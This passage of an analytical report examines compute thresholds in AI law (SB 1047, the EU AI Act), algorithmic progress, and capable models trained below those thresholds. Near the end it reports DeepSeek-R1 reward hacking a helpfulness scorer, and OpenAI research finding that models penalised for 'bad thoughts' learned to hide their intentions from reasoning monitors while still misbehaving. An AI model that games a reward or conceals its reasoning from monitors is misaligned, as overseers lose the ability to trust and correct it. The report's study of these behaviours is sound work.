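Legislators also had to decide what to do when one company trains another's model further (fine-tuning). The original developer may have no control over the result, especially if it has published the weights. The June text treated the result as a new model if the fine-tuning took more than 25 per cent of the compute used to train the original. Within two weeks, the committee had replaced this share with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least that much compute would create a new covered model and take on a developer's duties. Below the threshold, the original developer had to take reasonable care that modified copies did not pose unreasonable risks either.

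For a model just above 10^26 operations, the old and new rules hardly differ, since 3 × 10^25 is 30 per cent of 10^26. For a model trained with ten times as much compute, it is only 3 per cent. The fixed number is easier to apply, because a company doesn't need to know how much compute the original developer used, which is often secret. But it would also become outdated as models grew. The rule applied only to fine-tuning that started from a covered model, so further training of a slightly smaller model fell outside it. The final version added a minimum cost of $10 million, which made little difference at the time, since 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $31 million at Clark's price.

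The committee also added a power to revise the numbers. Under the final version that the Legislature passed, the state's Government Operations Agency would set both compute figures by regulation from 2027 and update them every year, subject to approval by a new Board of Frontier Models. If the agency missed the deadline, the old figures would stay in force until it acted. According to the committee's analysis, the revised definition was to reflect technological developments and apply to the models that posed the greatest risk of enabling critical harms.

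However, only the legislature could change the $100 million minimum, which the committee's analysis presented as a reassurance. The agency could raise the compute threshold as far as it liked, but lowering it would have achieved almost nothing, because a model had to meet both conditions. Suppose that by 2027 a developer could build a dangerous model with 10^25 operations. Even if the agency lowered the threshold to 10^25, the model would not be covered, because at Clark's price its training would cost a tenth of the minimum. SB 1047 also had no equivalent of the European Commission's power to designate individual models below the threshold.

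### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he wrote that by focusing only on the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", and that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous". He also complained that it held large systems to strict standards even for their most basic functions, whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings or with sensitive data. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted a law that was based on evidence about AI's development and could keep pace with it.

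Newsom was partly right about smaller models. After the June amendments, a developer could spend $90 million on a model as capable as any covered one and have no duties under the bill. Restoring the performance clause would have helped with that, but not with a specialised model, which might be dangerous in biology and still score poorly on general benchmarks. However, he did not name any small model that was dangerous in 2024, and he did not mention the annual revisions, which were the bill's main way of keeping up to date. He also complained that the bill was too strict on harmless uses of large models. If so, extending it to small ones would have made that problem worse. The veto did not protect anyone from small models, and it left California without such a law for large ones until a narrower bill, SB 53, succeeded in 2025.

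### A poor proxy or a first filter

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) had set out the evidence on smaller models two months earlier. Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI developer Cohere, pointed out that Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters, did much worse than Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion. Cohere's own Aya 23 8B easily beat BLOOM, though it had only 4.5 per cent as many parameters. On a public leaderboard for open models, the best daily scores of models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39 per cent to 77 per cent in two years.

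Hooker's examples are good evidence that methods and data were improving fast, but weaker evidence against the thresholds. She was counting parameters, and a small model trained on a lot of data can take more compute than its size suggests. Falcon 180B itself took well under 10^25 FLOP to train, by the estimate Bas used. Her examples show small models outperforming older, less efficient ones, which is still short of matching frontier models.

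Her objection to the choice of numbers is harder to answer. To justify 10^26, a government would need to predict which dangerous abilities appear at which scale. Scaling laws reliably predict only a model's loss. The record for particular tasks is mixed. Performance at writing code has followed a fairly regular curve over ten orders of magnitude of compute, but other abilities have improved erratically. Researchers also often fit these curves to fewer than a hundred models, because each data point requires a training run. Hooker concluded that neither threshold had any clear scientific support. This agrees with officials' explanation in 2023 that the numbers were based on the size of existing models.

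She used the executive order's separate threshold for biological models as a test case. By mid-2024, a protein model called xTrimoPGLM had been trained with about six times the 10^23 FLOP limit without clearly posing more risk than its predecessors. A developer could also avoid the lower limit by keeping biological sequences to just under half of the training data.

Hooker compared the thresholds to the birth weight below which doctors give a baby extra care. A fixed cut-off works for birth weights because they hardly change from decade to decade, whereas the relation between compute and performance changes every year. She suggested ranking models each year on an index of several measures, including compute, and examining the top 5 to 10 per cent. The European Union's poverty line is similarly relative, at 60 per cent of median income. Her approach would ensure that the threshold always applied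 to some models in use, which would keep it from becoming what she called "decorative". It would not guarantee the predictable number of models she hoped for, because 5 per cent of a growing total also grows. An index that includes test results also can't be the basis for duties that apply during training.

Heim and Koessler, who wrote partly in reply, agreed that compute was a crude proxy for risk but disagreed about how much that mattered. Environmental regulators in the United States first check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and do a full risk assessment only if it does. An initial threshold like this can be crude if exceeding it has mild consequences. In their view, a compute threshold should trigger notification, testing and a few precautions that a developer can drop if the tests find nothing. More burdensome duties need either better evidence of danger or a higher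 threshold.

SB 1047 only partly matched that advice. In June, the committee removed an exemption for developers who could give reasonable assurance that a covered model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. The final text still tied many duties to what was reasonable given the risk, but every covered model needed a safety protocol and, from 2026, a yearly independent audit, even if it turned out to be harmless.

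The two papers also drew different conclusions from the same estimate that techniques applied after the main training run can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Hooker took this as a reason to distrust any threshold based on training compute. Heim and Koessler suggested setting the threshold about ten times lower as a safety margin, and doubted that such techniques would let a model skip several generations. The tenfold saving in training compute that Epoch AI later estimated for GPT-5's post-training would just about use up such a margin, which the American threshold did not include.

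Heim and Koessler thought regulators should check every couple of months whether a threshold still made sense. They also argued that the AI Act's definition of "the most advanced" models must refer to whichever models are most advanced at the time, because lawmakers would have specified a date if they had meant one. California's deleted clause did specify a date, 2024, and so fixed a level of capability.

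### Three years of change in both directions

A simple calculation shows how far apart these two aims can take a threshold. Suppose first that the law should keep covering whatever 10^26 FLOP could buy in 2023, and that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year. After three years:

10^26 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP

A threshold with this purpose would have had to fall below even the European one by 2026. Now suppose that the law should cover models as prominent as GPT-4 was in 2023, and that the largest training runs grow fourfold each year:

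2.1 × 10^25 × 4^3 ≈ 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP

That is 13 times the American threshold. The two results differ by a factor of about 360, although they start from different amounts of compute. If both started from GPT-4's compute, they would differ by a factor of more than 1,700, so at these rates no single number can serve both purposes for long.

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, who found that the compute needed to reach a given level of language modelling performance halved about every eight months. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) converts this to 2.83-fold a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rounds it to three and gives the example of a model that needed 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 but would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024.

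More recent estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given level of performance falls vary widely. In February 2026, Ho reviewed them in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and gave a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range from twofold to fiftyfold. One common method is to pick a level of performance, find models that reach it with less and less compute, and measure the trend. Usually only a handful of models qualify, and the method has occasionally produced absurd rates such as 30,000-fold a year. In a simpler comparison, Ho notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on a broad test of knowledge, which implies a rate of two- to fivefold a year.

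The highest figure in *The Closing Window* comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned about advanced AI. The post looks at how quickly later developers can match a capability that someone has already reached, which is also what matters for a threshold meant to cover that capability. It finds progress of 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how the trends are averaged, and its author expected about 20-fold for the following year. At the other extreme, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates only 1.6-fold a year, but it holds model size and data fixed, so it leaves out improvements in the data.

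| Yearly reduction in compute needed | Source of the rate | Compute needed after three years to match 10^26 FLOP in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Gundlach | 2.4 × 10^25 |
| 3-fold | 2024 estimate, rounded | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI, best guess | 1.0 × 10^23 |
| 20-fold | MIRI, expected rate | 1.3 × 10^22 |
| 60-fold | MIRI, highest estimate | 4.6 × 10^20 |

The last row is hard to believe. A single A100 at peak speed performs 4.6 × 10^20 operations in about two and a half weeks, so at this rate anyone with one old chip could by now match a capability that would have cost around $100 million in 2023. A rate that fits a short period probably can't continue for three years. But even at the slowest rate in the table, the compute needed for the capability falls well below the American threshold, and at the threefold rate it falls below the European one in just over two years.

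Researchers also disagree about what drives this progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to the adoption of the Transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and data. Both help more at larger scale. In the paper's experiments, a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If most progress is of this kind, it depends on spending more on compute rather than on the passage of time, and it should slow down when spending does. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, though, so the conclusion about real models depends on extending the curves by another five orders of magnitude.

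Ho thinks better data, including synthetic data and distillation, explain much of the rest. An early example of distillation was DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of BERT's performance using about 3 per cent of its training compute. This kind of progress can benefit small developers immediately, provided someone else has already trained the large model.

Estimates of how fast the largest training runs grow differ much less. Heim and Koessler took the fourfold rate from Epoch AI's data on notable models since 2010. In May 2024, Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* recommended a figure of four- to fivefold a year, and in November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that compute for frontier language models had grown fivefold a year since 2020. At fivefold growth, the equivalent of GPT-4 three years later would take 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP, twice the figure above.

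The largest known run on Epoch AI's list, xAI's Grok 4, is smaller than either, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. But Grok 4 came out in July 2025, two years and four months after GPT-4, and fourfold annual growth over that time gives 5.3 × 10^26, close to what xAI used. Other companies had fallen behind the trend by then. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 fell short of the roughly 10^27 FLOP of pre-training that would have continued the pattern of earlier GPT models. The article attributes this to a shortage of chips and the discovery of ways to improve models with less compute, and describes the result as a pause. Epoch AI also expected growth to return to its earlier trend, though perhaps not for long.

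## What models trained below the thresholds could do in 2025

While the largest training runs grew more slowly than expected, developers using far less compute were catching up. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its trained parameters. A month later it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. DeepSeek published enough about both models to place their training compute well below 10^25 FLOP.

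### DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4

V3 is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. DeepSeek (2024) trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate from the model's design is:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a third of the European threshold, a thirtieth of the American one, and less than a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4.

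The training time gives a rough check on the estimate. Pre-training took 2.66 million hours on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. At the H100's peak 8-bit speed, this would allow 1.9 × 10^25 operations, so the estimate implies a utilisation of about 17 per cent. This is low, perhaps because DeepSeek ran the more delicate steps in slower, more precise number formats. Even at 50 per cent, the top of the usual range, pre-training would have used 9.6 × 10^24 operations, just below the European threshold. At $2 an hour, the whole training cost $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments.

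OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives scores for GPT-4's base model, before most of its post-training, on seven tests that DeepSeek later ran on V3's base model. The two companies put the same number of worked examples in the prompt for every test except GSM8K.

| Test | Content | GPT-4 base (%) | DeepSeek-V3 base (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 86.4 | 87.1 |
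| DROP | Reading comprehension and arithmetic | 80.9 | 89.0 |
| HumanEval | Short Python programs | 67.0 | 65.2 |
| GSM8K | Grade-school mathematics | 92.0 | 89.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 96.3 | 95.3 |
| WinoGrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | 87.5 | 84.9 |
| HellaSwag | Common sense about everyday events | 95.3 | 88.9 |

GPT-4 scores higher on five of the seven tests, mostly by a few points, so V3's base model was roughly its equal. The scores aren't strictly comparable, partly because OpenAI had included some of GSM8K's training set in GPT-4's training data. The companies also ran multiple-choice tests differently, which can change the scores. OpenAI showed the model all the answer options and had it pick one, whereas DeepSeek checked which option the model gave the highest probability.

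If the two models were about equal, the compute needed for GPT-4's performance fell by a factor of 6.4 in the 21 months between their releases, or a factor of just under three per year. This is close to the 2024 estimate of algorithmic progress by Ho and colleagues, which came from a quite different method.

### What reinforcement learning added

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe how DeepSeek turned V3 into a reasoning model. They started with an experimental version called R1-Zero. They gave V3's base model problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, and had it write several solutions to each one. A program marked the final answers and ignored the reasoning, apart from requiring a set format. Training then made the better solutions more likely, according to how each compared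 with the others for the same problem:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes eight solutions, two of them correct, and each correct solution earns a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct solution gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training reinforces a correct solution more strongly when fewer of the eight are correct.

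DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without showing it how to reason. As training went on, the model's solutions grew longer, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried alternatives. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. However, its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the final R1, DeepSeek therefore added training on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples, and more reinforcement learning.

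All this took 147,000 chip-hours, about 5 per cent of what V3 had needed, according to the appendix of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Erben and colleagues had guessed that it took around 20 per cent of the total compute. The difference hardly matters for the thresholds, because even at peak 8-bit speed the reported hours would add only 1.1 × 10^24 operations. That would bring R1's total to at most about 4.4 × 10^24, under half the European threshold.

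R1 was well ahead of the original GPT-4. It scored 90.8 per cent on MMLU and 92.2 on DROP. On Codeforces, a site for programming competitions, R1's rating was 2,029, above 96 per cent of human competitors. OpenAI had given GPT-4 a rating of 392, below 95 per cent of them, though the two ratings came from different contests. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5 per cent, while *ChatGLM* (2024) gives the original GPT-4 a score of 35.7. GPQA has more than one version, so the two models may not have answered exactly the same questions.

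DeepSeek concedes that its filters can't catch paraphrased test questions, so some scores on older tests may be too high. China's 2024 mathematics olympiad for high schools is a safer test because it took place after V3's training data ended. R1 scored 78.8 per cent, V3 43.2 and OpenAI's GPT-4o 10.8, although Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4o took more than eight times as much compute as training R1.

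R1 also matched o1, OpenAI's main reasoning model at the time, on AIME (79.8 against 79.2 per cent) and came fairly close on GPQA. Epoch AI has no figure for o1, but believes it took more than 10^25 FLOP because OpenAI probably built it on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. R1 is therefore a serious counterexample to the assumption that models below the European threshold would not match the most advanced ones. R1 was still clearly worse at recalling facts, correctly answering 30 per cent of the short factual questions in SimpleQA, against 47 per cent for o1. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers improves a model's reasoning but teaches it few facts.

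### Smaller models from OpenAI and Moonshot AI

OpenAI released two open-weight reasoning models of its own in August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the larger one as having 117 billion parameters, only 5.1 billion of them active per token. It puts the training data at "trillions" of tokens, which is too vague for the design formula, but it does give the chip time, 2.1 million hours on H100s. At 40 per cent of peak 8-bit speed:

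(2.1 × 10^6 hours) × 3,600 × (2 × 10^15) × 0.4 ≈ 6 × 10^24 FLOP

The chip is half as fast in 16-bit arithmetic, which lowers the estimate to 3 × 10^24. OpenAI would have needed a utilisation of 66 per cent in the faster format to exceed the European threshold, far above the usual range. The smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, took a little over a tenth as many chip-hours.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU (%) | GPQA (%) | AIME 2024 (%) | Codeforces rating |
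|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 86.4 | 35.7 | – | 392 |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | 87.2 | 49.9 | 9.3 | 759 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 88.5 | 59.1 | 39.2 | 1,134 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | up to 4.4 × 10^24 | 90.8 | 71.5 | 79.8 | 2,029 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3 to 6 × 10^24 | 90.0 | 80.1 | 95.8 | 2,463 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3 to 6 × 10^23 | 85.3 | 71.5 | 92.1 | 2,230 |

The scores for OpenAI's open models are from their highest reasoning setting, without tools. The smaller model took perhaps a fiftieth of GPT-4's compute to train, yet it about equals GPT-4 on MMLU and is far better at competition programming. It runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. Like R1, though, both models are weak on facts. On SimpleQA, the larger one got 17 per cent right and the smaller one 7 per cent.

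Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has just over 30 billion active parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, almost the same as V3. Epoch AI also thinks that OpenAI's small reasoning models, o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, were probably below 10^25 FLOP. It bases this only on their small size, which OpenAI hasn't disclosed. The results for gpt-oss-120b make this estimate more credible, since that model comes close to o4-mini on most tests and its chip-hours are public.

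Some of this performance comes from other models. In one experiment, DeepSeek fine-tuned its older V2.5 on reasoning that an early R1 model had helped to generate. V2.5 is an update of a model that Epoch AI estimates was trained with about 10^24 FLOP. After the fine-tuning, V2.5's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 74.6 per cent, the same as GPT-4o's, to 83.2 per cent, and its solutions became about twice as long. A small developer can do the same with any reasoning model whose output it can obtain, and the European count excludes the compute used to train that reasoning model.

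### Reasoning time that the count leaves out

Users can choose between three reasoning levels for gpt-oss-120b, which change how long it works on a problem before answering. The choice doesn't affect the model's parameters or its training compute.

| Test | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (%) | 50.4 | 80.0 | 92.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (%) | 67.1 | 73.1 | 80.1 |
| Codeforces rating | 1,595 | 2,205 | 2,463 |
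| MMLU (%) | 85.9 | 88.0 | 90.0 |

Longer reasoning nearly doubles the score on AIME but adds only four points on MMLU, which depends more on knowledge. A regulator who knows only a model's training compute can't tell whether it will solve half the AIME problems or nearly all of them.

Adding this computation to the training total would not help, because it is tiny for any one answer. The smaller gpt-oss model writes about 20,000 tokens on an average AIME problem, so at two operations per active parameter for each token, one solution takes:

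2 × (3.6 × 10^9) × 20,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP

An H100 at peak speed can do the computation for one such answer in less than a tenth of a second. A billion of these answers would take less compute than training the model. A developer also can't know before training how many questions people will ask or how long they will let the model reason.

Using more computation when answering a question helps in some cases but not others. R1-Zero's score on AIME problems rose from 77.9 to 86.7 per cent when it solved each problem repeatedly and gave its most common answer. OpenAI tried the same kind of voting with gpt-oss-120b on a set of multiple-choice biology questions and found no improvement.

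### Models between the thresholds

By Epoch AI's estimates, most of the leading American models of early and mid-2025 lay between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

| Model | Release in 2025 | Estimate (FLOP) | Basis and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February | 3.4 × 10^25 | Anthropic's comments on cost; 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 |
| GPT-4.5 | February | 6.4 × 10^25 | Inferred from benchmark scores |
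| Claude Sonnet 4 | May | 5.0 × 10^25 | Speculative; possibly a larger successor to Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Claude Opus 4 | May | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative; probably 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 |
| GPT-5 | August | No figure | Very likely less than GPT-4.5 |

The figure for GPT-4.5 may well be too low. tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, takes it as known that GPT-4.5 used ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4, which would put it at about 2 × 10^26. At Clark's price, Epoch AI's illustrative budget of $200 million for the model's pre-training would buy a similar amount, 1.9 × 10^26 operations. A page of technical notes, *GPT 4.5*, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect as saying that the company had to combine several computing clusters to train the model and was aiming for "another 10x jump", though he may not have meant compute alone. OpenAI also charged ten to fifteen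 times as much for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o, which suggests a much larger model. GPT-4.5 was therefore quite possibly above the American threshold.

GPT-4.5 was nevertheless a disappointment. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that he believed OpenAI found it worse at coding than an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that Epoch AI estimates was trained with about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. But scaling still worked. The blogger tmychow extrapolated from Meta's Llama 3 models, which differ in size but share similar methods, and found that GPT-4.5 did at least as well as its extra compute predicted. Other developers had found ways to get the same improvement with less compute.

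OpenAI used one of those ways, post-training with reinforcement learning, for GPT-5. Tripling the post-training budget had become at least as useful as tripling the pre-training budget, and far cheaper because the post-training budget was so small. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI didn't apply these methods to GPT-4.5, or post-train a smaller model until it had used as much compute as GPT-4.5, because reinforcement learning needs many experiments and purpose-made training problems, and experiments on a large model are slower and more expensive. OpenAI was also short of time, since Anthropic's models were ahead at coding and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023. It therefore did as much post-training on a smaller model as time and data allowed.

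Epoch AI regards the drop in training compute from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 as temporary, and expected GPT-5's successor to use more compute than GPT-4.5. By one estimate, developers could scale up post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training would soon no longer be a small part of the total, and scaling it further would take as much compute as scaling pre-training.

This explanation implies that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, but not how much less. If GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, GPT-5 was below the American threshold of 10^26. If GPT-4.5 took 2 × 10^26, GPT-5 had to use less than half as much to stay below it. That is plausible for a smaller model, and Epoch AI notes that most state-of-the-art models since GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute, or about 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

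### Models that developers treated as dangerous in biology

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, defines a "High" capability level for several kinds of risk. In biology, a model reaches this level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats that they could not otherwise get. This is close to the first hazard in the 2023 executive order, which concerned help for non-experts. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a system released in July 2025 that can browse the web and carry out tasks, as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI did the same for GPT-5's reasoning version in August. In May, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out a similar danger. Both companies described these steps as precautions,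 so the classifications don't prove that the models could give such help.

GPT-5 was probably trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, for the reasons above. No public estimate covers ChatGPT Agent, but it may well have been below the threshold too, because OpenAI released it between o3 and GPT-5, and Epoch AI puts o3 at less than three times GPT-4's compute. Claude Opus 4 could be on either side. Epoch AI's central estimate for it is above 10^26, but the probable range runs from 5×10^25 to 2×10^26.

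It is therefore more likely than not that at least one of the three models treated as high-risk in biology was below the American threshold of 10^26, but nobody outside the companies can show it. President Trump had already revoked the order by then, so no company had to report under it. All three were very probably above 10^25.

### Tests of biological capability

OpenAI also tested whether gpt-oss-120b, which is below both thresholds, could reach the High level. Because an attacker can modify an open-weight model, OpenAI made unreleased versions that no longer refused dangerous requests and trained them further to do as well as possible in biology or cybersecurity. It assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, and compared these versions with human experts, its own o3 and o4-mini, and open-weight models from three Chinese companies.

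| Biology test | Human comparison | Result for the models |
|---|---|---|
| 350 virology questions from the non-profit SecureBio | Human average, 40% | All above |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical knowledge | 80th percentile of PhD experts, 63%; experts' consensus, 80% | All above 63%, none above 80% |
| 108 short-answer questions on errors in published lab procedures | Median of 19 PhD scientists, 42% | All below |
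| 156 short-answer questions on errors in unpublished lab procedures | 80th percentile of 12 PhD experts, 36.4% | All below |

The models did well when they had to choose an answer and worse when they had to find and fix a practical error. Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b further training, partly aimed at that weakness, but found that it still did not match the experts on the short-answer tests. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the model did not reach the High level.

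o3 didn't reach the level either, so low training compute was not the obvious reason the model fell short. On OpenAI's tests, the modified gpt-oss-120b scored one point higher than o3 on practical knowledge and lower on the rest. On four further tests by SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than an updated R1 with web access. According to OpenAI's summary, however, SecureBio's broader assessment found the model below o3 in reliability and depth.

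OpenAI wanted to release the model, so it had an interest in a reassuring result, but it asked SecureBio, the evaluation group METR and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the methods. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked most urgent. A more basic limit is that these tests measure how well a model answers questions, while the executive order and OpenAI's definition of "High" are both about how much a model helps a non-expert. Measuring that would take an experiment with novices.

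OpenAI also argued that releasing gpt-oss-120b would add little risk because other open models were about as capable. Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 came out while OpenAI was still testing, and on biology they were competitive even with the modified gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI had not given these models the same extra training, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them. The argument is reasonable for a single release, but the next developer can make it too, and the models anyone can download can then become much more capable without any one release adding much.

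In *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, Epoch AI expects capabilities to be widely available without restrictions less than a year after they appear in the leading models, in open models that run on a personal computer. This forecast is about capabilities in general, and the practical skills that the models lacked in biology may spread more slowly. If it holds for those skills too, an open model comparable to ChatGPT Agent would exist by mid-2026.

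### Tests of hacking and loss of control

OpenAI tested cybersecurity skills with more than 100 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver must break into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text. It ran each challenge 16 times and estimated how often at least one of 12 attempts would succeed. On the professional-level challenges, the version of gpt-oss-120b with extra cybersecurity training came within 3 percentage points of o3.

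In a harder test, the models had to carry out a complete attack on a simulated network, in five scenarios with 30 trials each. No model completed any scenario, even when OpenAI supplied a rough plan. Wallace and colleagues had no human baseline but expected a professional to complete all five. OpenAI notes that better software around a model could raise its results, so these are probably lower bounds. They still suggest that in mid-2025 both gpt-oss-120b and o3 fell well short of the second hazard in the order, automated attacks on a wide range of targets. o3 had several times the training compute of gpt-oss-120b, so a threshold between the two would not have separated a dangerous model from a safe one.

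The third hazard was the evasion of human control through deception or obfuscation. OpenAI's closest category is self-improvement, the ability to do AI research and engineering. gpt-oss-120b scored about the same as o4-mini at fixing real software bugs and two points lower at reproducing code changes by OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI judged gpt-oss-120b below the High level. These tests measure skills that a model might need to escape control, but not whether it would deceive anyone.

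At one stage of R1's training, DeepSeek used a second model to score R1's answers for helpfulness. The scores kept rising while R1's performance on programming problems fell, because R1 was exploiting flaws in the scoring, a behaviour known as reward hacking. This shows that a model trained with less than half of 10^25 FLOP could learn to satisfy a measure without doing what its developers wanted, though that is far from evading human oversight.

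OpenAI reports a result closer to the order's wording. In earlier research, it found that models penalised in training for "bad thoughts" in their written reasoning could learn to hide their intentions while continuing to misbehave. OpenAI therefore did not train the reasoning of the gpt-oss models this way, so that developers can monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. Anyone who downloads the models can undo that choice with further training.

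## The growing number of models above 10^25 and the European debate on raising it

While DeepSeek and others built capable models below the European threshold, many other models crossed it. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had taken at least 10^25 FLOP to train. Four came out in 2023: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and Inflection-2 from the start-up Inflection. The other 29 followed within about a year and a half, though one, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, was still in training.

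### Who had crossed the thresholds by mid-2025

Twelve developers had models on the list. OpenAI had eight, Google six and Anthropic five. xAI, Meta, Inflection, the Chinese company Zhipu and France's Mistral had two each, while ByteDance, Huawei, Nvidia and the Saudi oil company Aramco had one each. Mistral was the only European developer, and neither of its models was far above the threshold. Epoch AI put Mistral Large at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and Mistral Large 2 at 2.1 × 10^25.

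Only two models had central estimates above the American threshold. The first was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025 and which had an estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI is fairly confident of this figure because it is based on the training time, xAI's available hardware and the company's statements. The other was Claude Opus 4, for which the estimate is speculative.

Epoch AI had to infer the training compute of seven of the models from their benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fitted an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute was known. It included only models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, since the models whose compute it was estimating were probably that efficient too. For each of the seven, it then read off the compute that each score implied and took the median across benchmarks.

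Epoch AI tested the method on models whose true compute it already knew, and wrongly placed two of them above the European threshold. It estimated 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3 70B, which had used 6.3 × 10^24, and 1.5 × 10^25 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, which had used 7.9 × 10^24. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro are on the list with estimates of 1.6 × 10^25 each, so an average error, a factor of 2.2, could put either of them below the threshold. The list would have had 55 models in mid-2025 if it had included all 22 that Epoch AI couldn't rule out.

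The method also becomes less accurate over time. As algorithms improve, new models reach a given score with less compute, so a curve based on older models overestimates the new models' training compute. For this reason, Epoch AI did not apply the method to Gemini 2.0 Pro. It also did not apply it to reasoning models, because their scores depend partly on how long they spend on each answer. Eight of the 33 models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, therefore have no compute estimate. Epoch AI included them because of their performance and the amount of hardware their developers had.

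### Forecasts of the count

The two main forecasts both rely on Epoch AI's database, so they don't independently confirm each other. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning start from the total computation that companies will use for AI, which they expect to grow about fourfold a year. They assume 30 to 40 per cent of it will go into training models for release, and divide this among models of different sizes according to past patterns. In 2023, for example, about 90 per cent of training compute went into models within a factor of ten of the largest, Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

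Their result depends heavily on the share of a year's training compute that the largest run uses. If it uses half, at most two developers can train at that scale, while if it uses 5 per cent, up to twenty can. This is one reason their ranges are wide. Their median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26, with a range of 45 to 148 for the higher threshold.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts instead from the size of the largest training run, which depends on how much a company invests in hardware, how much computation a dollar buys, and how long training lasts. On past trends, that size grows 4.6-fold a year. The forecast also assumes that the number of notable models grows 18 per cent a year and that the number near the frontier grows more slowly. The median forecast was 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, about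 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The 2027 figure would be only about 10 in a conservative scenario, in which investment stalls once companies have finished the data centres already under construction, and about 80 in an aggressive one.

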